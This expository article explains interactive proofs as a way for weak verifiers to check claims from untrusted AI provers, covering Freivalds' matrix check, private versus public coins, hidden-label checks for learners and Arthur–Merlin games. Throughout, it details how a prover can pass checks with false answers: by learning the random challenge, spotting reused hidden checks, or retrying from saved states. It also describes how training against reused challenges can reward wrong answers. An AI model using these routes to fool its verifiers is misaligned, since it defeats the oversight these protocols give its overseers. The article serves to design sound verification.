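# Interactive protocols for checking answers from untrusted AI provers: turn order, number of rounds and private randomness

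## How questioning can expose a false answer

In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover before deciding whether to accept its claim. Two groups of complexity theorists introduced the idea independently in 1985. Until then, a proof was a static object that a reader could check step by step, as Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. An interactive proof adds an exchange of messages and tolerates a tiny chance of accepting a false claim.

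Questioning a prover is useful when redoing its work would take too much effort. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer that hands a computation to a cloud server and must check the result with much less effort than the computation would take. The same difficulty arises when the untrusted party is an AI model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records, then answers yes or no for each law to report whether the company has broken it. An expert could check the report by reading all the records, but that would take a lot of expert time for a single training label.

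### The parties and the two guarantees

The prover makes a claim and answers questions about it. The verifier, which may be a program, a smaller model or a person, asks the questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. In each round, the verifier sends a challenge, usually random, and the prover replies. The transcript records the exchange. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) writes it as (y, q₁, a₁, …, q_R, a_R), where y is the claimed answer, R is the number of rounds, and qᵢ and aᵢ are the query and reply in round i.

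*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the speaking order in its definition of a protocol. Each party computes its next message from the input and the messages so far. The order matters because a message can depend on earlier messages but not on later ones.

A good verifier guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that at least one honest prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim, with certainty in the definition of Amit and colleagues and with high probability in looser ones. Soundness means that for every prover, even one with unlimited computing power, every input x and every wrong answer y, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, called the soundness error. This probability is taken over the random choices the two parties make during the exchange, not over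 inputs.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that is short enough to work through in full. A prover receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C with the claim that C = AB. Schoolbook multiplication would cost the verifier n³ multiplications of numbers. Instead the verifier

1. draws a vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip;
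2. computes Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr;
3. accepts if Cr = A(Br).

That takes three products of a matrix with a vector, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000 the verifier performs 300 million multiplications in place of a trillion. (Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but no known method gets down to n².)

If C is correct, the test always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = C − AB has a nonzero entry somewhere, say d in row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr = 0, so row i of D multiplied by r must come to zero:

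d · r_j + (the other terms of the row) = 0.

Once coin flips have fixed every entry of r except r_j, the other terms add up to a fixed number. Since d is not zero, at most one value of r_j solves the equation, and the last coin flip gives that value with probability at most 1/2. A wrong C therefore passes one draw with probability at most 1/2, and k independent draws with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty draws bring the soundness error below one in a million, and at n = 10,000 they take less than one per cent of the arithmetic needed for schoolbook multiplication.

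To illustrate the bound, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the prover gets one entry wrong and returns (4, 4) and (10, 9).

| r | Cr | A(Br) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 9) | (4, 8) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 19) | (8, 18) | caught |

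### What goes wrong when the prover knows the vector

If the order is reversed and the prover learns r before it sends C, it can always pass the test with a false C. It computes AB, picks any nonzero matrix E with Er = 0, and returns C = AB + E. Then Cr = ABr + Er = ABr. Such an E exists for every r when n is at least 2, because each row of E only has to be orthogonal to r. In the example, if the prover knows that r = (1, 1), it can return the rows (1004, −996) and (10, 8), and both sides of the test equal (8, 18).

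Repeating the test does not fix this. If the prover knows k vectors in advance and k is smaller than n, some nonzero row is still orthogonal to all of them, so one false matrix can pass all k tests. The error probability after twenty draws, previously below one in a million, is now 1.

The failure suggests three questions, and they apply to any protocol of this kind.

In Freivalds' check, the prover fixes all its answers before the challenge arrives. It sends C first, and the answer to a challenge r is Cr, so C determines the answers to all 2ⁿ possible challenges. A message that fixes later answers in this way is a commitment.

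The verifier must keep the challenge vector r secret until it has received the matrix C, after which it can safely publish r. A prover that learns beforehand only that the first entry of r is 0 can falsify the entire first column of C and still be certain to pass the check with that r. Other protocols require the verifier to hide some of its random bits even while the prover is answering, although a conversion from the 1980s can replace hidden bits with visible ones by adding messages.

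Guan and colleagues describe a danger for any verifier that reads a long message by asking for pieces of it: the prover can take the first query into account when it replies to the second. Suppose C is too large to send, so the prover keeps it and answers questions about it. The verifier sends r and asks for Cr, and the prover honestly computes A(Br) and sends that. The verifier then asks for the one entry of C that it needs, and the prover makes one up. The test has passed, but the prover did not take both answers from a single matrix.

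### A fresh draw is different from a secret method

The 1/2 bound holds even if the prover knows that r comes from fair coin flips and has studied the verifier's program for as long as it likes. The proof requires only that the coin for r_j is still random once C exists. Amit and colleagues state soundness against provers that have the verifier's full specification, and Shu and colleagues make explicit that the prover's input leaves out only the verifier's random seed.

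An auditor who always recomputes the last column of C depends on keeping that choice secret. Once someone learns it, they can falsify any other column without being caught, and the auditor has to invent a new method. A verifier that has revealed r, by contrast, only has to flip its coins again after the next claim.

In software, a fixed vector r is easy to mistake for a random one. If a program seeds its random number generator with a value written into the code, r is effectively a constant, and anyone who reads the code can compute it.

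### Soundness against every prover, and average accuracy

Soundness has to cover every prover because a check's detection rate on real mistakes, though simpler to measure, depends on which mistakes are in the test set. Consider a version of Freivalds' check that always uses r = (1, 1, …, 1), and so compares row sums. It always catches an error in a single entry, whereas a random r catches it only half the time, so the fixed version would look better on a test set of accidental slips. But a prover can always get past it by adding 1 to one entry and subtracting 1 from its neighbour in the same row. A prover that has trained against the check, or that an adversary controls, has no reason to make the kind of errors in the test set.

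A language model's accuracy is an average in the same sense. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, whose model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and answers his question with 42. The score guarantees nothing about this particular answer, but a sound verifier is guaranteed to reject any wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s, whichever model produced it.

The prover's correctness is still guaranteed only on average over inputs. The paper defines a model's verifiability, β, as the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer on a randomly drawn input, and it shows that the model must then be correct with probability at least β − s. If β = 0.9, this lower bound is only 40% with a single Freivalds draw (s = 1/2), but almost exactly 90% with twenty draws, because s is then close to zero.

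Some protocols are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, distinguish this computational soundness from statistical soundness, which holds against every prover. Under computational soundness, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computing power, for instance enough to break a cryptosystem. With AI provers, the guarantee therefore depends on what future models will be unable to compute. Guan and colleagues are wary of relying on this, and cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would give a faster attack on the problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography.

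When the verifier is itself a language model, even the weaker guarantee is usually unattainable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) asks whether the guarantees in earlier work bound false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over a distribution of tasks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) shows why the difference matters. In theory, a false claim survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ, where q is its chance of passing one round. For Freivalds' check, q is provably at most 1/2, but there is no such proof for a language model, which may miss a flaw in every round if it lacks the knowledge to see it. The paper therefore claims only that the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, the verdicts fell to near chance.

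### What changes when the prover is a trained model

Completeness means that a perfect honest prover exists. Amit and colleagues stress that it does not cover a prover that is only almost honest. A trained model is at best almost honest, so it can make a true claim and then fail to defend it.

Shu and colleagues built a benchmark, Merlin-Bench, to measure how often AI agents fail to convince a verifier of a true claim. Its verifiers reject an ideal honest prover at most once in ten billion exchanges, so practically every rejection is the agent's own failure. On the 40 cases with several rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 21 on average, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra in 9.3. Sol had the right method in 8 of the cases it failed, and Terra in 7. Some of the failures were clerical. When the prompt included instructions such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time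 for the final submission, Terra's passes rose from 9 to 14.

An acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence than a rejection. The benchmark's verifiers accept a false claim with probability at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. At Sol's success rate, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by more than four million, while a rejection only about doubles the odds that it is false. For Terra, a rejection multiplies those odds by 1.3, which is almost no evidence. These factors hold for claims about as hard as the benchmark's.

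Reusing challenges during training can also teach a model to give wrong answers that pass the check. In the reinforcement learning scheme of Amit and colleagues, the model gives an answer, the learner simulates the verifier's queries, and the model replies. Only transcripts that end in acceptance change the model's parameters, so training favors answers and replies that win acceptance. If each episode uses a fresh random challenge, a wrong answer is rewarded with probability at most s. But if the designers reuse a pool of 500 vectors to check products of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, some wrong products will pass with every vector in the pool, and training could settle on one of them even if nobody leaks the list. Shu and colleagues protect the problems themselves in a similar way. Their evaluator generates each instance from a new random seed, so an agent cannot have seen it before.

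The operator of a model can copy it, save its state and reload it, so a dishonest operator can easily retry. If each wrong answer has a chance of 2⁻²⁰ of passing, about a million attempts with fresh draws give a 63% chance that at least one passes, so a verifier has to limit the attempts or lower its soundness error to match. A verifier that controls the machine can use the same ability to restore the model to a saved state between questions, which keeps each answer from depending on the other questions.

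## Challenges the prover cannot see: hidden coins and hidden samples

In Freivalds' check, the verifier can publish its random vector as soon as it has the matrix. In other protocols, the verifier computes a question from coin flips and keeps the results secret while the prover answers, because the test is whether the prover can work them out. Coins used this way are called private coins.

### Telling two graphs apart

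A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming, which anyone can check edge by edge. Nobody knows how to write a comparably short proof for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Such a proof would have to rule out all n! renamings of a graph with n vertices, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings for 20 vertices.

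In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a protocol in which the verifier asks the prover a question instead of reading a written proof. Both parties know two graphs, G₀ and G₁, which the prover claims are not isomorphic.

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin b, which is 0 or 1, and draws a random renaming π of the vertices.
2. It applies π to G_b and sends the resulting graph H.
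3. The prover replies with a guess b′.
4. The verifier accepts if b′ = b.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to only one of the two graphs. A prover with enough computing power can find out which, so it always passes. If the claim is false, every H arises from G₀ in exactly as many ways as from G₁. For example, G₀ could be the path 1–2–3 and G₁ the path 1–3–2. Shuffling either one gives a path whose middle vertex is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. A prover that receives a path with vertex 1 in the middle therefore learns nothing about b. It can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right. More computing power would not help, so the soundness is statistical.

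An honest prover tells the verifier only a bit that the verifier already knew, so the verifier comes away convinced that the graphs differ and with no other new information. (Researchers have since trained neural networks to play both parts in a graph task of this kind.)

### The cost of a leak and of a predictable coin

If the prover learns b before it answers, it can send b back. The verifier then accepts two isomorphic graphs as non-isomorphic with probability 1, no matter how many rounds it runs.

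Learning π helps the prover as much as learning b. The prover can undo the renaming, recover G₀ or G₁ with its original labels, and see which one it has. Careless software can also reveal b. Suppose the verifier renames the vertices but lists the edges of H in the same order as the file for G_b. The edge order usually follows a different pattern in each file, so the prover can identify the graph from that pattern without being given b or π. After the prover replies, the verifier can safely reveal both b and π, as long as it draws new ones for the next round.

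A partly predictable coin also raises the soundness error. When the claim is false, H contains no information about b, so the prover's best strategy over many rounds is to guess the most likely sequence of coins, and the soundness error is the probability of that sequence. With a fair coin and 20 rounds, every sequence has probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If the verifier picks G₀ 70% of the time, the prover can answer 0 in every round and pass with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. That is more than 800 times the error with a fair coin, and the verifier would need 39 rounds instead of 20 to bring it back down to one in a million.

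The verifier needs to pick each graph independently of its earlier picks, as well as equally often. A verifier that tries to look random might switch graphs in 70% of rounds. Each graph then comes up half the time, but a prover that answers 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on passes 20 rounds with probability ½ × 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.0006.

### Replacing the secret with a measurement

Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that every interactive proof with private coins can be replaced by one for the same claims in which the verifier shows its coins as soon as it flips them. This applies even to the graph protocol, which seems to need hidden coins. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, by Arnon and Rothblum, notes that theorists like public-coin protocols because they are easier to analyze and manipulate. For instance, the methods for merging rounds start from public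 coins.

The size of S, the set of messages that the verifier could have sent, depends on whether the graphs are isomorphic. Assume for now that neither graph has a symmetry, meaning that every renaming other than the trivial one changes it. G₀ then has n! different relabelled versions, and so does G₁. If the graphs are not isomorphic, these two collections don't overlap, so S has 2·n! members. If they are isomorphic, the collections are the same, so S has only n!. The prover can therefore prove that the graphs are not isomorphic by proving that S has the larger size.

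The verifier cannot count S, but it can test its size by random hashing. A hash function assigns a k-bit string to every graph. The verifier picks the function at random from a family in which any two different graphs get independent, uniformly random strings.

1. The verifier draws a hash function h and a target string y and sends both.
2. The prover looks for a graph H in S with h(H) = y, and sends it with the b and π that produce it.
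3. The verifier accepts if h(H) = y and π applied to G_b gives H.

The more members S has, the more likely one of them is to hit the target y. Apart from the single vertex, the smallest graphs without symmetries have six vertices, so this example uses n = 6. S then has 1,440 members if the claim is true and 720 if it is false. With k = 12, there are 4,096 possible targets. If the claim is false, the chance that some member hits y is at most 720/4,096, or 17.6%. If it is true, the expected number of hits is p = 1,440/4,096 = 0.35. Subtracting p²/2 to allow for double hits leaves a chance of at least about 29% that some member hits y.

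An honest prover thus passes at least 29% of these tests and a dishonest one at most 17.6%. The verifier runs many tests at once and counts the passes. With roughly 1,250 tests, the chance of rejecting an honest prover and the chance of accepting a dishonest one both fall below one in a million, whereas the private-coin version needs 20 rounds.

Graphs with nontrivial symmetries have fewer than n! relabelled versions, which would make the count too low. The usual fix is to count pairs, each made of a relabelled graph and one of its symmetries. A graph with s symmetries (including the trivial one) has n!/s relabelled versions, each with s symmetries, so there are n! pairs.

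Seeing h and y doesn't help the prover, because the two input graphs have already determined S. But the verifier must still draw h and y fresh, because a prover that knew them beforehand and could choose the graphs for its claim would pick an isomorphic pair with a relabelled version that h maps to y.

### Counting the added rounds

For these graphs the conversion adds no rounds, since both versions consist of one message from the verifier and one reply. The prover also no longer has to answer the original question. This works because everyone knows 2·n! in advance.

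In other protocols, only the prover may know how many different messages the verifier could send. Arnon and Rothblum work through a one-round protocol in which all messages are equally likely. If the verifier flips ℓ coins, there are 2^ℓ possible coin strings. The converted protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover states N, the number of possible verifier messages.
2. The verifier sends a random hash test for messages. The prover returns a message α that passes it and its own answer β to α.
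3. The verifier sends a second hash test, this time for coin strings. The prover returns a coin string ρ that passes it.
4. The verifier accepts if it would have sent α with the coins ρ, and would then have accepted β.

The tests support the claims that there are at least N messages and that 2^ℓ/N coin strings lead to α and to acceptance. A prover defending a false statement cannot satisfy both. Suppose the original protocol has a soundness error of 1/1,000. However well the prover answers, at most one coin string in a thousand leads to acceptance, so at most N/1,000 messages can have 2^ℓ/N accepting strings, and at most N/100 can have a tenth of that number. The first hash test will probably hit none of these messages, and if the prover returns some other message, the second test will probably hit no accepting coin string.

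Hash tests detect only large gaps, so the original protocol's error has to be small. To reduce it, designers usually repeat the private-coin protocol in parallel before converting it. When some messages are more likely than others, Goldwasser and Sipser group them into classes of similar probability, and the prover makes its claim about the class with the greatest total probability.

The original protocol in this example has one round, and the converted one has two, plus the opening message with N. For a protocol with r rounds, the parties need one hash test for each verifier message and a last one for the coins. The converted protocol therefore has r + 1 rounds plus the opening message, so the conversion adds only one round and one message, whatever the value of r.

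### What the conversion costs an honest prover

The extra work for the prover is a greater burden than the number of rounds. In the private-coin protocol, the prover receives H and must determine which of two graphs it matches. Ordinary software does this for 20 vertices in a fraction of a second. In the public-coin version, the prover must find a relabelled graph with a prescribed hash among 2 × 20! (about 4.9 × 10¹⁸) candidates. A plain search through all of them, at a billion graphs a second, would take about 154 years.

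Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that no general conversion can avoid such a loss if it treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes, running them and using their replies without examining how they work. This holds even for protocols, such as the graph protocol, from which an honest verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

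Arnon and Rothblum explain that the theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of cryptography depends on them. To pass the hash test, the prover must find coins that would have led the verifier to a message with the hash y. This requires inverting the verifier's program, since the prover has to find an input that produces the desired output. If that program contains a one-way function, an efficient prover cannot do this, even if it could easily answer the verifier's original questions.

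Hada's *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity* points out that Vadhan's argument for this limit works only if the new prover and verifier are barred from looking at the input they share. Hada proves a similar limit without that restriction, but only under a non-standard assumption about what is hard to compute. Arnon and Rothblum describe the protocols used to prove such limits as "arguably contrived". The theorem therefore does not settle whether a particular useful protocol has an efficient public-coin version.

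Arnon and Rothblum also prove a loose converse for protocols whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. If one-way functions of a certain type do not exist, every such protocol with a small enough soundness error has a public-coin version that keeps the prover efficient and adds only a constant number of rounds. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions do exist, so the result is mainly useful for identifying the obstacle to conversion. It shows that a given protocol can be converted efficiently whenever the prover can invert one specific function derived from it.

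They give a second solution for protocols in which the prover can count coin strings. The parties rebuild a conversation of the private-coin protocol bit by bit. Suppose 1,000 coin strings are consistent with the conversation so far. The prover states how many of them would make the next bit 0 and how many would make it 1, say 600 and 400. The verifier checks that the numbers add up to 1,000 and then picks 0 with probability 0.6. At the end, exactly one coin string must be left, and the verifier checks that it produces the whole conversation. Inflating a count does not help a cheating prover because, although the verifier takes that branch more often, the prover must then account for more coin strings than exist. If the honest prover's counts are exact, the soundness error does not grow.

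This method works well when the verifier flips few coins. With 20 coins, the prover can try all of the roughly one million coin strings. Arnon and Rothblum apply the method to a protocol for checking that a graph is close to bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be split into two groups with almost all edges running between the groups. However, the method can add many rounds. A one-round protocol with 190-bit messages, long enough to describe a graph on 20 vertices, becomes a protocol with 380 rounds.

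A prover of limited ability may therefore be able to defend a true claim only if the coins are hidden. A model might reliably recognize which of two graphs it has received but have no way of finding a relabelled graph with a given hash. Under the public-coin protocol, the verifier would still reject false claims, but it would also reject this prover's true claims. To work with such a prover, the verifier has to keep its coins hidden, which in practice means protecting its random seed, its logs and any memory it shares with the prover.

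### Checking a learner with hidden labels

The secret can also be data. Suppose a company trains a classifier on a very large data set and gives it to a client who has far fewer labelled examples. The client can estimate the classifier's error rate from a few hundred examples. But if the estimate is 20%, the client cannot tell whether this type of classifier can do no better or the company stopped training early.

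Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification in 2021 to deal with this. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning from examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as follows. An unknown function f labels each input 0 or 1, and opt is the lowest error rate on f of any rule in a fixed class. The verifier sees only labelled examples at random inputs, but the prover can look up the label of any input. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must either reject or end with a hypothesis (a learned rule) whose error rate is at most opt + ε, except with probability δ. If the prover is honest, the verifier must end with such a hypothesis with high probability. Some of the results use a multiple of opt in place of opt.

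To find out how good the best rule is, the verifier may need labels for inputs it chooses, and must ask the prover for them. It can test the prover's honesty by mixing in inputs whose labels it already knows.

Say the verifier sends 1,000 inputs in random order and secretly holds the labels of 100 of them. The prover labels all 1,000, and the verifier rejects if any of the 100 comes back wrong. A prover that mislabels 5% of the inputs, or 50, escapes only if all 50 fall among the 900 unchecked ones. The probability is

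(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (851/951) ≈ 0.0045,

or a little under half a per cent. If the prover knows which inputs the verifier will check, it labels those correctly, puts all 50 wrong labels elsewhere and escapes with certainty. Partial knowledge is already valuable. A prover that recognizes 50 of the 100 checks can place its wrong labels among the other 950 inputs, and its chance of escaping rises to about 6%.

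The batch limits how much the prover can lie, but a few lies can still go undetected. A prover with five wrong labels instead of 50 goes undetected 59% of the time, and one with a single wrong label goes undetected 90% of the time. The method also requires f to have a definite label for each input. If the labels come from human annotators and an honest prover agrees with them only 98% of the time, the verifier will wrongly reject it in 87% of batches. Allowing up to four mismatches lowers that to about 5%, but a prover with 50 wrong labels then passes 43% of the time.

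### When the hiding works

The hidden inputs must look exactly like the others. This is easy when all the inputs are independent random draws, but learning algorithms often query inputs that are related to one another.

Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits and the verifier wants to know how often the seventh bit affects the label. It needs the labels of two strings that differ only in that bit, but a million random examples will almost certainly contain no such pair. Instead, the verifier can take one labelled example w, flip its seventh bit to get w′, and ask the prover to label both strings, sent in random order. Each string is uniformly random, so the prover cannot tell which label the verifier already knows. The verifier has a 50% chance of catching a prover that lies about one label, and always catches one that lies about both.

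Gur and colleagues extend this trick to larger sets of queries. For an algorithm that makes Q queries, the verifier picks one position at random, puts a labelled example there and generates the other Q − 1 queries to fit around it. A prover that lies about one query goes undetected with probability 1 − 1/Q, so the verifier repeats the procedure a number of times proportional to Q. For Q = 1,000, a prover that lies once in every repetition has a 37% chance of going undetected over 1,000 repetitions and a 0.7% chance over 5,000.

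Three conditions make this possible. Each query, on its own, must have the same distribution as the verifier's examples. Given any example as one query, the verifier must be able to generate the rest. It must also choose all the queries before it receives any answers. Gur and colleagues leave to future work algorithms that choose later queries based on earlier answers.

Where the conditions hold, verifying can take far fewer examples than learning. One of their protocols covers rules that depend on only k of the n input bits, when the verifier doesn't know which k. The number of examples needed to learn the best such rule grows with log n. Their verifier needs about 2^k examples, times a polynomial in k and 1/ε, regardless of n.

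The honest prover's computing power also matters. Gur and colleagues show that if this power is unlimited, a verifier can check the learning of any class of rules with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε. They consider the model trivial in that case and focus on protocols in which the honest prover is efficient too.

Hidden labels also become less useful when the verifier reuses them, because the prover can work out which inputs are checks. If a second batch contains the same 100 checks and 900 new inputs, the prover can compare the two batches and identify the checks as the inputs that appear in both. An operator who may resubmit labels for one batch can start from labels that passed and change one at a time, and each rejection exposes a check.

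### Public coins and private queries in statistical algorithms

A hidden check convinces only the verifier that hid it. Another client has to trust that verifier or repeat the protocol, and the company may not be willing to take part again. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a scheme meant to avoid this. The learner publishes a hypothesis and a certificate once, and anyone can check them against their own data.

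They consider algorithms that use data only through statistical queries. A query returns the fraction of a population that satisfies some condition, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, fits this description. Its queries are adaptive, meaning that each one depends on earlier answers.

If the algorithm flips no coins, the certificate is the list of answers. The verifier runs the algorithm with the published answers to recover all k queries, then checks all the answers together on its own sample. The sample size must be proportional to log k, whereas a learner that has to answer the queries one after another needs a sample of about √k. For 10,000 queries, √k is 100 and the natural logarithm of k is about 9 (both bounds also contain constants and other factors). The verifier saves data but no computing time, because it still runs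 the whole algorithm.

One modest sample can serve for thousands of queries, but only if they were all chosen independently of it. A prover that had seen the sample could choose its answers, within the tolerance, to steer the algorithm towards queries on which that sample is misleading. The client's data therefore has to be as fresh as a random challenge, and a client who returns a rejected certificate for revision should test the next one on new data.

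Algorithms that flip coins are harder to certify because the verifier cannot trust the prover to flip them fairly. Ngo and Kim divide such an algorithm into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the verifier draws random bits and sends them to the prover, which runs the algorithm up to the next draw and reports the answers to its queries. The prover therefore knows the coins when it answers. If the true fraction is 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.01, it can report anything from 0.49 to 0.51 and choose the error based on the coins. An algorithm that works only when errors are independent of its coins could then fail.

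Ngo and Kim therefore require the algorithm or protocol to be correct even if whoever answers the queries sees all the coins drawn so far. Under this condition, they study what happens when the verifier shows or hides its coins and its queries to its own data.

| Verifier's coins | Verifier's queries | What Ngo and Kim prove |
|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | the verifier can send nothing but coins and check all answers in one batch at the end |
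| shown | hidden | the protocol can be converted to the form above, with the same completeness and soundness |
| hidden | shown | one batch of checks at the end is still enough, but the parties have to interact |
| hidden | hidden | neither theorem applies |

If the verifier reveals its coins, hiding its queries gives no extra protection. Everything the verifier does within an epoch follows from the coins, the prover's messages and the answers to earlier queries, so the prover can work out the next query and supply the answer itself. The verifier checks every answer later, but it needs answers from its own data that are three times as accurate as before, and the prover has to answer up to k more queries. Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash function can also turn a protocol in this form into a published certificate.

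Hidden coins remain useful for algorithms that fail when the prover knows their coins. The verifier can run such an algorithm itself, send the prover one query at a time and check all the answers at the end. This may take as many rounds as there are queries, and it produces no certificate for a third party to check.

Ngo and Kim also find a lower bound on the number of queries. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer had proved that verification can require a sample proportional to √d/ε², where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class of rules is. A batch of k queries with a tolerance close to ε needs only about (log k)/ε² examples. If k were small, the verifier would need fewer examples than Mutreja and Shafer's bound allows. So log k must be at least proportional to √d, which means the number of queries grows at least exponentially in √d. The bound on queries applies to verifiers that show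 their queries. Ngo and Kim do not settle whether a verifier that hides both its coins and its queries could use fewer.

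## Swapping and merging rounds: Arthur–Merlin games

In Freivalds' check, a prover that sees the vector before it sends the matrix can always cheat. The verifier can still safely reveal its tests first if it draws many more of them, and how many depends on the length of the proof. The same calculation shows how to reduce a protocol from several rounds to one.

László Babai introduced the games behind this result in 1985. In the account by Babai and Moran (1988), the verifier is King Arthur, who can only flip coins and show the results. The prover is Merlin, who has unlimited ability but whom Arthur does not trust. They take turns writing strings, which are then read by a referee, a fast program that flips no coins and decides the winner. Merlin's best play must win with probability above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false.

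In an MA game, Merlin sends a proof and Arthur then flips coins to test it. In an AM game, Arthur flips his coins first and Merlin sees them before answering. MA and AM are also the names of the classes of problems that such games can decide. Freivalds' check follows the MA order, and the hash test for non-isomorphic graphs follows the AM order.

Turn order also affects who can check an old proof. Anyone who finds an MA proof in an archive can flip new coins and test it. An AM proof is written for one particular string of coin flips, so a later reader must trust that the string was random. Babai and Moran suggest taking the string from a source that everyone accepts, such as a Geiger counter, or from a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

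### Drawing the tests before the proof

Every MA game can be turned into an AM game. Suppose the proof has m bits, and an honest proof passes every test. If the claim is false, each of the 2^m possible proofs passes a random test with probability at most 1/3.

When the proof comes first, Merlin must commit to one string. That string passes t independent tests with probability at most 3⁻ᵗ. For five tests, this is at most 1/243, or about 0.4%.

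When the coins come first, Arthur publishes t tests and Merlin looks for any string that passes them all. Arthur drew the tests without knowing which string Merlin would send, so each particular string still passes all of them with probability at most 3⁻ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the 2^m strings passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

2^m · 3⁻ᵗ.

For a 100-bit proof, 68 tests bring this below 1%. An honest Merlin can ignore the coins and send the proof he would have sent without them, so he still always passes, and finding the proof is no harder. MA is therefore contained in AM.

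A report that answers yes or no for each of 100 laws has 100 bits. A written proof is much longer. If a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, each token carries 17 bits, so a 1,000-token proof has 17,000 bits. The verifier then needs 10,730 tests, because each extra bit of proof adds about 0.63 of a test.

If honest proofs sometimes fail a test, the verifier has to decide by majority vote, which takes more tests. Babai and Moran show that when each test gives the wrong verdict with probability below 1/3, the majority verdict of t tests is wrong with probability below about 0.943ᵗ. Using this bound in place of 3⁻ᵗ gives the second row of the table.

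| Tests needed for a 1% soundness error | Proof first | Coins first, 100-bit proof | Coins first, 17,000-bit proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest proof always passes; one failure means rejection | 5 | 68 | about 10,700 |
| honest proof passes over 2/3 of tests; the majority decides | 79 | 1,256 | about 200,000 |

*Arthur-Merlin Games* (Beame and Phelps-Goodman, 2004) generalizes this step. Showing Merlin the coins multiplies his chance of winning by at most the number of proofs he could send. Some games reach that limit. For example, if Arthur draws a random 100-bit string and Merlin wins by sending the same string, Merlin's chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ when he moves first and 1 when he moves second.

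### What the worst-case figure means

About 10,700 tests is a worst-case bound for an unrestricted prover, which could search all 2^17,000 strings. The bound assumes that every string is a separate opportunity to cheat.

In a particular protocol, many false proofs may pass or fail on the same random choices. For Freivalds' check on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 64-bit whole numbers, the matrix C has 64 million bits, so the general bound gives a batch of more than 64 million vectors, but 1,007 are enough. If a wrong C passes every vector in the batch, the error D = C − AB has a nonzero row whose product with every vector is zero. Dividing that row by 2 until at least one entry is odd leaves a pattern of odd and even entries, and each vector must select an even number of the odd ones. A random vector does so with probability 1/2. There are fewer than 2^1,000 such patterns, so the chance that any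 of them survives 1,007 vectors is below 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%.

Testing with 1,007 vectors takes about three times as much arithmetic as schoolbook multiplication, so the verifier would do better to multiply the matrices itself.

A real model cannot search 2^17,000 strings, so it might fail against far fewer than 10,700 tests, but the argument doesn't establish a smaller number that a verifier could rely on. A prover that knows the tests may not have to search. If Freivalds' check uses too few vectors, the prover can directly calculate a false matrix that passes.

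Publishing a large enough batch of tests in advance protects better against repeated attempts than testing afterwards. With 68 published tests and a 100-bit proof, there is a 99% chance that no proof of the false claim passes, so retrying against the same tests doesn't help the prover. With five fresh tests after each proof, about 170 attempts could give the prover an even chance of success. The 99% figure assumes that the claim is fixed before the verifier draws the batch. If the prover can choose among false claims after seeing the tests, m must also include the bits of the claim.

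### Why the reverse swap is harder

Nobody knows how to turn every AM game into an MA game. In an AM game, Merlin's answer can depend on Arthur's coin flips. To speak first, he would need a short message that works for most of the results Arthur might get. If Arthur flips 20 coins, Merlin could send a table of about a million answers, but with 200 coins the table would be too long to send.

The hash test for non-isomorphic graphs has this difficulty, since each test requires a relabelled graph with a different hash. *Randomized Verification*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, gives graph non-isomorphism as an example of a problem that can be settled in two messages but is not known to be in MA.

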